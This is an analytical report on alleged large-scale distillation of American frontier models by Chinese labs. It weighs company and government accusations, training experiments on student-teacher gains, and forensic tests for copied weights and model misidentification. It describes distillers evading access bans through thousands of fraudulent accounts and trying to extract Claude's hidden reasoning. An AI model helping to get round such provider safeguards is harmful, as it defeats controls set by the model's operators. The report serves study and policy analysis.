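When a distiller puts a question to an American model, the company that runs the model logs the account, the time and the text. According to Lawfare, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported in February 2026 that distillers had targeted their models. US government agencies have since made their own accusations. The companies have good evidence that somebody collected their models' answers on a large scale, and fairly good evidence of who it was. They have published very little about how much the answers helped the distillers.

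### What the companies reported

Anthropic gave the most detailed account in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). The company said that three Chinese labs had generated over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the labs could not have bought it openly.

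On 10 June Anthropic wrote to two senators about a larger campaign. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
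| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering and reasoning through long tasks |

Most of this is "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) describes software engineering and agentic reasoning as Claude's most commercially valuable skills. DeepSeek, the company people most often accuse of copying, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges in the table. Some of its requests asked Claude to grade answers against set criteria, which would have given DeepSeek a ready-made scorer for reinforcement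 learning. Others asked for inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's models to avoid such subjects.

Google reported a case involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reported that OpenAI linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link.

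### Who was behind the accounts

Anthropic said in its February post that it had identified each of the three labs "with high confidence". It compared IP addresses, request metadata, and the computers the traffic came from. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people behaving the same way on their services. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched data in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff.

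Anthropic's records, if it has described them accurately, are strong evidence that people at these labs used Claude, but weaker evidence of what they used it for. Engineers in China want a good coding assistant as much as engineers elsewhere do, and American security agencies say MiniMax also used Claude's coding tool for its own software development. Labs also test competitors' models, and thirty runs of a 5,000-question test would account for all of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges.

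Anthropic says the requests didn't look like ordinary use because they were highly repetitive, came from hundreds of coordinated accounts and focused on a few skills that are valuable for training. Someone running a benchmark would also have little reason to ask for tactful answers about dissidents. So most of the traffic was probably distillation, though the totals may include some ordinary work. Anthropic also says that one network of resold accounts mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers, which makes an exact count difficult.

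MiniMax is the clearest case. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and the timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Millions of requests moving together suggests that somebody was collecting answers from the best model available, though an individual engineer seeking help with code might also switch that quickly.

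The link to Alibaba is weaker. "Operators affiliated with" a company could be its own researchers, contractors, or a supplier that sells training data to several labs. Alibaba has about as much reason as anyone to buy such data, but a supplier might have sold the same data to its competitors.

### How much data this is

The Alibaba campaign's 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days averaged 640,000 a day, or about 26 a day for each account. A busy programmer could send that many, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts.

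The exchanges would be a tiny amount of data for pre-training but a very large amount for imitation training. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens of answers, the total would be about 58 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the text on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. But DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples in the main round of imitation training for R1. Alibaba's exchanges would be 36 times that number, and DeepSeek's own 150,000 would be nearly a fifth of it.

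The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much training material the distillers ended up with, because a single example can take many exchanges. If an agentic coding task takes 50 exchanges, 28.8 million exchanges contain only 576,000 tasks, and a careful lab would throw out those that Claude got wrong.

### What the US government added

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, sent government departments a memorandum on distillation. He wrote that entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models (PBS, 2026). He acknowledged that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Asia Times). He said the harm was that foreign companies could release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China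 of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

The accusations then became more specific. TechRadar reported that the State Department sent its diplomats a cable that mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that a senior White House official accused Moonshot in July of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3.

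On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, accusing six firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies also listed the models and skills involved, alleging, for instance, that StepFun used Claude and GPT-5 models to improve the coding and agentic functions of its Step 4 model.

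The agencies went much further than Kratsios had in April. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said it significantly shortened development times. If that is right, distillation has materially accelerated Chinese AI. But the agencies didn't estimate the time saved, and they inferred distillation's central role from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale can't establish that role, because a lab might collect billions of tokens either because its models depend on them or because they are cheap and might help a little.

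At $15 per million tokens, the list price for output from Anthropic's mid-sized models in 2025, 150,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each would have cost DeepSeek about $4,500. The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. Including the purchase at these prices would barely change the figure. The cost that matters is how much DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce equally good data itself, which the agencies didn't estimate.

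Some details in the advisory are also hard to reconcile with the public record. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models". At least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later updates to R1 and V3, but then most of the list is irrelevant to how DeepSeek made the models that drew so much attention in January 2025. The agencies also date this distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025.

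The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Moonshot could have used without deceiving anybody. It also includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for one Google model. These slips suggest that someone assembled the lists from mixed material without checking them very carefully, so relying on any single entry would be unwise. They do not refute the main accusation, and the agencies may have intelligence that they can't publish.

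It is also unclear how much independent confirmation the government's statements provide. American companies share information with the agencies, and a statement based on Anthropic's logs would add no new evidence. Some details, such as DeepSeek's alleged interest in legal and creative writing, go beyond what Anthropic had published, but they could also have come from a company's records.

### China's reply and the double standard

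The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the June accusation either. DeepSeek's statement to Nature's referees about R1 is still the fullest answer from any accused firm, and it covers only one model and one American company.

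A better defence is that distillation is normal practice and the American companies are applying a double standard. The first claim is largely true. Toner notes that Google makes its smaller Gemini models by distilling larger ones, and that academics commonly distil commercial models without anyone objecting. But Google owns the models it distils, and the academics are not building competing products. The American companies object to a competitor that collects answers under false names after they have refused to sell to it.

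The charge of a double standard has more force. American labs trained their models on enormous amounts of text without asking most of the people who wrote it, and they are defending copyright suits as a result. Anyone who thinks that was fair should explain why learning from Claude's answers is not. One possible reply is that Claude's users accept terms that forbid building a competing model, while most of those writers hadn't agreed to anything. Even so, the double standard affects only whether the American companies are entitled to complain, not whether the copying happened. People who defend distillation as normal tend to concede that it did.

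### Is it espionage?

Some newspapers call copying through model access espionage. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) also describes foreign entities "cracking into" American networks. Kratsios had written about false accounts and about prompts that get a model to reveal more than it should, neither of which involves breaking into a network.

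If the companies are right, the methods were covert, but it is less clear whether the information was non-public. A distiller gets the same kind of answers from Claude as an ordinary user. Kevin Wolf, who used to run export controls at the US Commerce Department, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model "is not exporting the model".

The first of two arguments for counting distillation as espionage is that millions of well-chosen answers may reveal something that no single answer does. Toner suggests that distillation could amount to improper acquisition of trade secrets if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data. American law protects compilations of individually public facts. But in most distillation the distiller makes the compilation, and the answers are new text, not copies of Anthropic's training data.

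The second argument is about the reasoning that companies hide from customers. Anthropic says Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning. Getting hidden reasoning by deception is much closer to espionage, but it's unclear how much anyone obtained, because a model's account of how it might have reached an answer can be plausible and still differ from its actual reasoning.

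So most of the logged activity is better described as breach of contract and possibly fraud, with the extraction of hidden reasoning as a borderline case. The Chinese state's role doesn't change this much. The three agencies said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered them. A company can also commit espionage without acting for a state.

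Congress seems to find existing law inadequate. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of the companies responsible for such copying and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The bill's title calls the practice theft, but a country can punish it without deciding whether it is spying.

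### From logs to faster progress

If distillation counts as espionage, the evidence of access and taking is much better than in the court cases. The companies that collected the answers probably also used them, since collecting them took so much effort. But the logs cover only what happened on the American company's computers, so they can't show which answers went into training or how good the model would have been without them.

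Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese labs' advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, and it used the claim to defend export controls on chips. It may have seen a lot in the MiniMax case, but it hasn't published a comparison that would isolate the effect of the extraction. Better coding in MiniMax's next model wouldn't be enough evidence, because a lab collects coding answers when it is already working on coding, and the model would probably have improved anyway.

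The counts could also be too low or too high. Companies can count only the campaigns they detect, and Toner describes their success at detecting misuse as mixed. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, describes Anthropic's figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified. The think tank wants stronger protection against distillation, but it warns that "convergence does not establish causation". Chinese engineers have made real gains, and benchmark scores can't separate those from the gains due to distillation.

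SCSP's own chart illustrates the problem. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, and the values are approximate:

| Date | American lead over the best Chinese model |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 points |
| January 2025 | 3 points |
| November 2025 | 9 points |

A later comparison puts Kimi K3 five points behind Claude Fable 5. The gap narrowed mostly before January 2025, whereas the three agencies trace the campaigns back only to "at least late 2024". It then widened during 2025, when, by the agencies' account, several of the companies were distilling heavily. This timing makes it hard to credit the logged campaigns with closing the gap. They could still have kept it from widening further, and Chinese labs may have been distilling undetected in 2023 and 2024.

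## Training experiments: how much a model gains from another model's outputs

To measure how much a model improves by learning from another model's answers, researchers can train one model with those answers and another without them. The American companies' logs can't be used to measure this. Small models have gained a great deal in such experiments, especially in mathematics and code, but a lab like Moonshot starts from much larger and better models than most of these experiments used.

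### How a model learns from another model's answers

A lab that distils through an API, the interface through which customers' software uses a model, first sends the teacher a large set of questions and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict each saved answer one token at a time. For each token the training program computes:

loss = −log *q*

Here *q* is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "divide" and the student had given that word a 20% chance, the loss is 1.61. The program adjusts the student's weights to lower the loss, which makes "divide" more likely next time. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning.

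The original technique of 2015 also uses the teacher's probabilities:

loss = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*)

The sum runs over every possible token *x*, and *p*(*x*) is the teacher's probability for it. Suppose the teacher gives "divide" 60%, "factor" 30% and "expand" 10%. The student learns only that "divide" was right if it trains on the saved answer, but the probabilities also show that "factor" would have been reasonable. A distiller with only API access can partly make up for not seeing the probabilities by asking the same question many times, but it has to pay for every answer.

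In a newer technique, on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token, which corrects mistakes the student actually makes. This technique also normally requires the teacher's probabilities, so labs use teachers whose weights they have. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes various forms of distillation as widely used in the year's frontier models.

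### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Early experiments suggested that copying barely worked. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, about 70 crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

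On tests of facts, coding and problem solving, however, the imitators did no better than the models they started from. They had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure, but not what it knew. These are their scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Imitation data | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
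| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

Training the models to imitate ChatGPT broadly made them worse at this test, while training on about 6,000 examples aimed at the one skill it tests closed nearly two thirds of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT.

Gudibande and colleagues blamed the weak base models, which had learned too little in pre-training. They thought that a lab with a base model as good as a competitor's could easily copy that competitor's behaviour. DeepSeek and Moonshot have far better base models than these researchers had in 2023, so the study gives little reason to think that copying would fail for them.

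### Copying a reasoning model

DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025, when it trained smaller open models on the same 800,000 or so examples that it had used for R1. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion in total, which is about 0.03% of the amount of text in V3's pre-training. The students in this table are all versions of Alibaba's Qwen models:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
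|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| R1 itself | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o's score of 9.3% on AIME. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the experiment as ordinary supervised fine-tuning on generated text, although Epoch AI describes it as using R1's full probabilities. Because the students were trained on text, a lab with only API access could do the same if it could get the teacher's complete reasoning, which American companies usually hide.

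The comparison between the two 32-billion-weight models is good evidence that copying can beat independent work. DeepSeek trained one on R1's examples and gave the other more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without them. The second model scored 25.6 points lower on AIME. But R1-Zero, which was built on V3's much larger base model, almost matched R1 on AIME without copying. Copying seems to help less when a model has a strong base, as the leading Chinese labs' models do.

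DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which could not have picked up o1's reasoning from the web because Alibaba released it a month before OpenAI previewed o1. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own tuned version. So a model can learn to reason without copying a reasoning model, though this one scored far below the 55.5% that a newer model of the same size reached by training on R1's outputs.

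Distillation probably transfers ways of working more easily than facts. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) found that distilled models used more logical connectors than models trained only by reinforcement learning, and more often tried several approaches to a problem. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested skills and facts separately. One teacher had facts that the student lacked, and another could solve a kind of branching problem that the student could not. The student learned the skill but not the facts, perhaps because the teacher cannot reward a fact that the student never writes down.

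### The strongest teacher is often not the best

The best model is not always the best teacher, so American models may be less valuable to Chinese labs than their quality suggests. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared teachers as part of more than 1,000 controlled experiments on training data. Each experiment typically used 31,600 examples to train the same 7-billion-weight Qwen model, then averaged its scores on eight tests. Replacing R1 as the teacher with QwQ-32B, a smaller and generally weaker model from Alibaba, raised the average from 42.3 to 44.2 when the examples were about code and from 41.6 to 44.2 when they were about mathematics.

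They then used QwQ-32B to make 1.2 million examples. Training on these raised the model's average score on twelve tests from 24.0 to 55.3, compared with 42.9 for the 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek itself distilled from R1. The new model was trained on 50% more examples than DeepSeek's, but much of the gain came from better questions and a better teacher. Discarding wrong answers made no significant difference, so a distiller may be able to use more of the outputs it collects than expected.

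The Allen Institute for AI ran into the limits of imitation with *Olmo 3* (2025), a fully open model. Its researchers trained a version with 32 billion weights on about 2.25 million examples, many of them with reasoning written by QwQ-32B or R1. Further fine-tuning on reasoning from another strong model, Qwen3 32B, "outright hurts", they wrote. They found a different use for Qwen3's answers by pairing them with worse ones from a tiny model and training Olmo to prefer the better of each pair. Reinforcement learning came last:

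| Stage | AIME 2025 | Logic puzzles | Following precise instructions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 66.2 | 70.5 | 37.0 | 85.3 |
| After preference training | 70.7 | 74.5 | 34.4 | 85.2 |
| After extended reinforcement learning | 78.1 | 80.1 | 68.1 | 86.4 |

After imitation, the model already had most of its final score in mathematics, but it learned to follow precise instructions mainly through reinforcement learning.

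Later experiments suggest why strong models can be poor teachers. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), models with 671 billion and 235 billion weights often taught less well than QwQ-32B, and models from an unrelated family often did worse too. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two equally accurate teachers, one of which had learned to keep its reasoning short. Students scored 56.88 with that teacher and 58.96 with the other. In November, *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reported that the better teacher was the one whose likely next tokens already overlapped more with the student's.

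A student model can also get worse before it improves. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a student's accuracy on olympiad problems fell from 40% to between 15% and 25% within ten training steps. It had started writing long, self-correcting solutions before it could do so reliably. It took 30 to 55 steps to recover and only then began to improve.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) recommends the stronger teacher model when candidates differ substantially, partly because it supplies more usable training data. This advice might apply to choosing between Claude and an open model for long software tasks. For mathematics, however, the best teacher in OpenThoughts was a Chinese model that anyone could download.

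### How much text the labs collected

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, used that experience to judge Anthropic's accusations of February 2026 in his newsletter, Interconnects. By Anthropic's count, Moonshot and MiniMax had 16.4 million exchanges with Claude between them. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange:

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

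Olmo 3's imitation data came to about 20 billion tokens, so the two companies may have collected 8 to 20 times as much. Lambert thought this could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But the total depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange, and at 2,000 tokens it would be only 33 billion. In a long coding task, each exchange may also repeat the earlier conversation, so a simple count can include the same text many times.

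The same calculation for DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges gives 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. Lambert expected these to have a "negligible" effect on DeepSeek's next model and guessed that a small team had been experimenting. Yet Epoch AI points out that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, which is only slightly more than the higher estimate of what DeepSeek collected.

Lambert and Epoch AI can both be right. DeepSeek's 4 billion tokens included hundreds of thousands of complete solutions, which it used to teach models much weaker at reasoning than R1. By the time it was querying Claude, DeepSeek already had good reasoning models, and it used some of its exchanges for grading and politically safe replies. But the small number of tokens doesn't prove the effect was negligible, since 31,600 examples were enough for Guha and colleagues to tell a good teacher model from a worse one.

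### What copying saves in compute

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold, which is roughly the compute gap between many Chinese labs and the American leaders. The reduction varies a lot between tests. Models distilled from R1 matched the GPQA scores of other models that used several times more pre-training compute, and the MATH scores of models that used at least hundreds of times more.

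For broader ability, Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, which competed with similar-sized models after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch treats that saving as an upper bound on distillation's effect because distillation was only part of the training method. It also cites GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI presumably distilled from GPT-5. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the mini model only about 56% of the time, although OpenAI's mini models are often worse than its full models at recalling facts.

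If better algorithms halve compute needs every eight months, a threefold saving is worth about 13 months of ordinary progress:

8 × log₂ 3 ≈ 12.7 months

That would be a very large acceleration, but it probably far overstates how much Chinese labs gain from American models, because it compares a lab that distils with one that has no teacher model. Without Claude, a Chinese lab could distil its own larger models, use another company's open-weight model or pay experts to write solutions. Its gain from Claude is only Claude's advantage over the best of these alternatives.

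### Why reinforcement learning limits copying

In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, because another model's answer may be one it would almost never write. Generating these attempts takes most of the compute in this training, and Interconnects notes that a distiller can't replace them with another model's output.

In August 2026, Lambert argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation matters less than it used to because reinforcement learning now contributes more of a model's final performance. He thought it was still very useful when a lab moves into a new field where American models were far ahead, such as research-level physics. Answers from a frontier model can get the student model started, but a lot of work remains. Even while the student is learning to imitate those answers, good questions are often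 harder to get than good answers.

Lambert also thought that Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late for Kimi K3 to have been trained on its outputs. This conflicts with the White House official's accusation in July that Moonshot had distilled Fable to build K3. The official may have had evidence from Anthropic's logs, so it is hard to say who is right.

Beren Millidge, the Zyphra developer who doubts that cutting off access would hamper Chinese labs much, agrees that the big gains come from reinforcement learning. A model needs to solve some problems before it can improve this way, and training on another model's reasoning helps it reach that point. Without another model to copy, a lab could have its own model attempt each problem many times, train it on the correct solutions and repeat. Millidge says this works but uses more compute. The lab could also hire Chinese experts to write solutions,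 much as American labs pay experts through companies like Mercor. He suspects that Chinese labs distil because models are much cheaper than people and easier to manage.

If he is right, Chinese labs that lost access would mainly have to spend more money and use more compute, which could still cause some delay for a lab already short of chips. Lambert and Millidge both help to build models that learn from other models' outputs, so they know the work well but also have a reason to play down its harms. Neither offers a measurement from a large Chinese model.

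### The case that copying matters more

*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) reports a counterexample to the White House's claim that distilled models fall short of the original. Z.ai's GLM 5.1, which some people allege is a distillation of Claude Opus 4.6, beat Opus 4.6 on a private test of ten hacking scenarios. The test's vulnerabilities were not public, so Z.ai could hardly have trained its model to pass it. Two newer American models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, beat GLM 5.1.

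Chinese models have also done well on other tasks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, reports that Kimi K3 beat Fable on WebDev Arena, which compares web pages created by models, and was at the frontier in writing fast code for AI chips. A student model can evidently outperform its teacher, and *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that this is also possible in pre-training, where weaker teachers sometimes improved stronger students.

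However, a student that beats its teacher must have learned something elsewhere, for example from its own reinforcement learning. These results are good evidence that copying doesn't stop a model from surpassing its teacher, but weak evidence that the model needed to copy. If Z.ai did distil Opus, copying might have supplied most of GLM's ability or only a convenient start.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* argues that Chinese researchers have set out to copy frontier reasoning, which it calls the most expensive capability to build. Copying reasoning would save a lot of money if it is that expensive, but DeepSeek reports that the training run that taught R1-Zero to reason cost only $202,000. Reasoning through long software tasks probably costs much more to develop, and most of the exchanges that Anthropic logged were about such tasks.

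A November experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that a teacher behind an API can help only with imitation. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student consulted such a teacher while working on long tasks. The training program then used the successes it achieved with this help to score the student's own attempts:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.8 |
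| Imitating the responses from consultations | 55.4 |
| Full method, but learning from the student's unaided successes | 52.1 |
| Consultation and reinforcement learning, without distillation | 47.5 |

The teacher's help raised the score by 7.7 points compared with learning from the student's own successes, and the new method scored 4.4 points higher than plain imitation. On a separate test of agentic skills, the trained 9-billion-weight model scored 30.3, nearly matching the 30.6 of a 35-billion-weight model of the same generation. If this also works for much larger students, access to American models could become more valuable as labs do more reinforcement learning, the opposite of what Lambert expects.

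## Forensic tests: telling a stolen model from an independent one

Training experiments can show how much a lab would gain by copying another model, but not whether a particular lab did so. To find out, researchers look for traces in the finished model, and each method of copying leaves different traces.

| Route | Trace in the model | Trace elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Matching numbers layer by layer, similar behaviour, often the same tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) | No early training records |
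| Distillation | The teacher's phrasing and errors, sometimes its name | The teacher's query logs |
| Stolen algorithmic secret | Probably none | A method that appears without the experiments that would have led to it |

It should be easy to recognise a model built on American weights, but it may be impossible to recognise one that owes its quality to a stolen idea.

### Comparing weights

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test based on the order of the computing units in a neural network. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and shuffling them along with their connections wouldn't change the model's answers. So if two labs start training from different random numbers, there is no reason for similar units to end up in the same positions in their models.

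The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other, then checks whether the partners are in the same positions. If the models are independent, the pairing is a random shuffle. Even in a layer with only ten units, the chance of all ten lining up by luck would be:

1 / 10! = 1 / 3,628,800

Real layers have so many units that even a partial alignment can be overwhelming evidence that two models are related. Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The developers of one model had trained it on another 750 billion tokens after copying it. Zhu and colleagues also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, came from Meta's Llama 2.

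A thief could defeat this test by shuffling the model's units after copying it, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second version that first realigns the units. This version also works when the two models have different architectures. It doesn't provide exact probabilities as the first version does, but it reliably separated related models from 141 independent pairs.

Training on the same web pages shouldn't produce a false match. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a model's random starting weights leave a fingerprint that survives training, and that models with different starting weights kept different fingerprints even when trained on the same data in the same order. Post-training is unlikely to hide a copy. One layer-by-layer statistic in *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) fell by 53% from its peak during one model's pre-training,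 but changed by at most 10% in later training stages.

Outsiders can't compare a Chinese model with GPT or Claude because they don't have the American weights. OpenAI and Anthropic do, and they can download many of the Chinese models they complain about. Their public complaints have been about distillation. If either had found its own weights in a Chinese model, it would have had a strong reason to say so, though also some reason to hide an embarrassing breach. Their silence is decent evidence that the Chinese models anyone can download are not copies, but it isn't evidence about models that a spy service keeps to itself. The test also wouldn't catch a lab that used stolen weights only to distill a model of its own, because Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent.

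### Did Huawei copy Qwen?

The best-known public accusation based on weights involves two Chinese companies. On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights. Four days later a group called HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that Huawei had built the model from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, suggested that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning that it had turned an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and trained it further.

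One test compares models using the four kinds of matrix that relate tokens to one another. For each kind, the standard deviation of the numbers in each layer's matrix gives a curve from the first layer to the last. The correlations between the Pangu and Qwen curves were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973. They averaged 0.927, while most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also worked on a known case, a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from one of its own smaller models.

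There were other clues. Zhang (2025) reported that Huawei's published code still contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". According to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a former employee claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen.

Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, replied the next day. It denied building Pangu through "incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). It acknowledged using other open-source code but said it had followed the relevant standards, as Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported. HonestAGI's analysis has since disappeared from GitHub, according to The Decoder.

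The correlation is suggestive but weaker evidence than it looks. The method reduces each matrix of millions of numbers to a single number. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so each curve has only 48 points, and neighbouring points are probably similar. Correlations within the Qwen family went as high as 0.9, and some of those models had little in common beyond their developer's methods. Two companies following similar published recipes might also get similar curves. Yoon and colleagues compared only twelve models, too few to show how often a score like 0.927 arises by chance. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes another weight-based fingerprint, lists accidental matches in large collections of models as a problem needing more study.

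The other clues are also inconclusive. The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused Qwen's code, but a developer can reuse code without using the weights. Pangu's tokeniser also differs from Qwen's, and Yoon and colleagues could only guess that Huawei had replaced part of the vocabulary.

Both models are public, so anyone could run a test that compares individual units instead of layer averages. A shared recipe could not easily explain a match between units. Even a perfect match would not show espionage, because Alibaba had published the weights. Huawei's offence would be misrepresenting where its model came from.

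### Models that give the wrong name

A simpler clue that people often cite, a Chinese model calling itself ChatGPT or Claude, is usually weak evidence of theft. A model asked "Who are you?" produces a likely answer, not one drawn from inner knowledge of who made it, and the web contains a lot of text in which the answer is ChatGPT.

Many models occasionally misidentify themselves. *Who do LLMs self identify as* tested 190 models with short identity questions and found that about 60% gave a name other than their own at least once, though the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. American models also sometimes claim to be Chinese ones. Google's Gemini-Pro has claimed in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin, and *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 has called itself both ChatGPT and DeepSeek when asked in Chinese.

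Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves as other models. They attributed this to hallucination rather than copying, because the models wrote quite differently from the ones they named. That difference is strong evidence that a company hadn't simply relabelled ChatGPT, but weak evidence against distillation, since a model trained partly on ChatGPT's answers would also write differently from ChatGPT.

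A wrong name is stronger evidence when the model gives it consistently and without prompting. Kimi K2.5 has introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi". The name Claude is also stronger evidence than ChatGPT, because the web probably contains much less text in which a chatbot says it is Claude. Lambert thinks Chinese models call themselves Claude because their developers trained them on Claude's outputs, including its reasoning. He says that without the reasoning, the data would be hard to train on and the models probably wouldn't pick up the name.

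A model's correctly naming its developer is weak evidence that it was built independently, because developers can train a model to stop naming another company. Microsoft openly used GPT's outputs to make Phi-4, yet Phi-4 mostly says that Microsoft developed it.

### Scoring how much a model has copied

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, a 2025 paper at the language-processing conference ACL, Lee, Zhou and colleagues tried to turn clues like these into scores. In the first of their two tests, software repeatedly rewrites a set of prompts to trick a model into revealing another identity. DeepSeek's V3 claimed to be another known model in 25% of attempts, R1 in 29% and Alibaba's Qwen-Max in 25%. Claude and ByteDance's Doubao almost never did.

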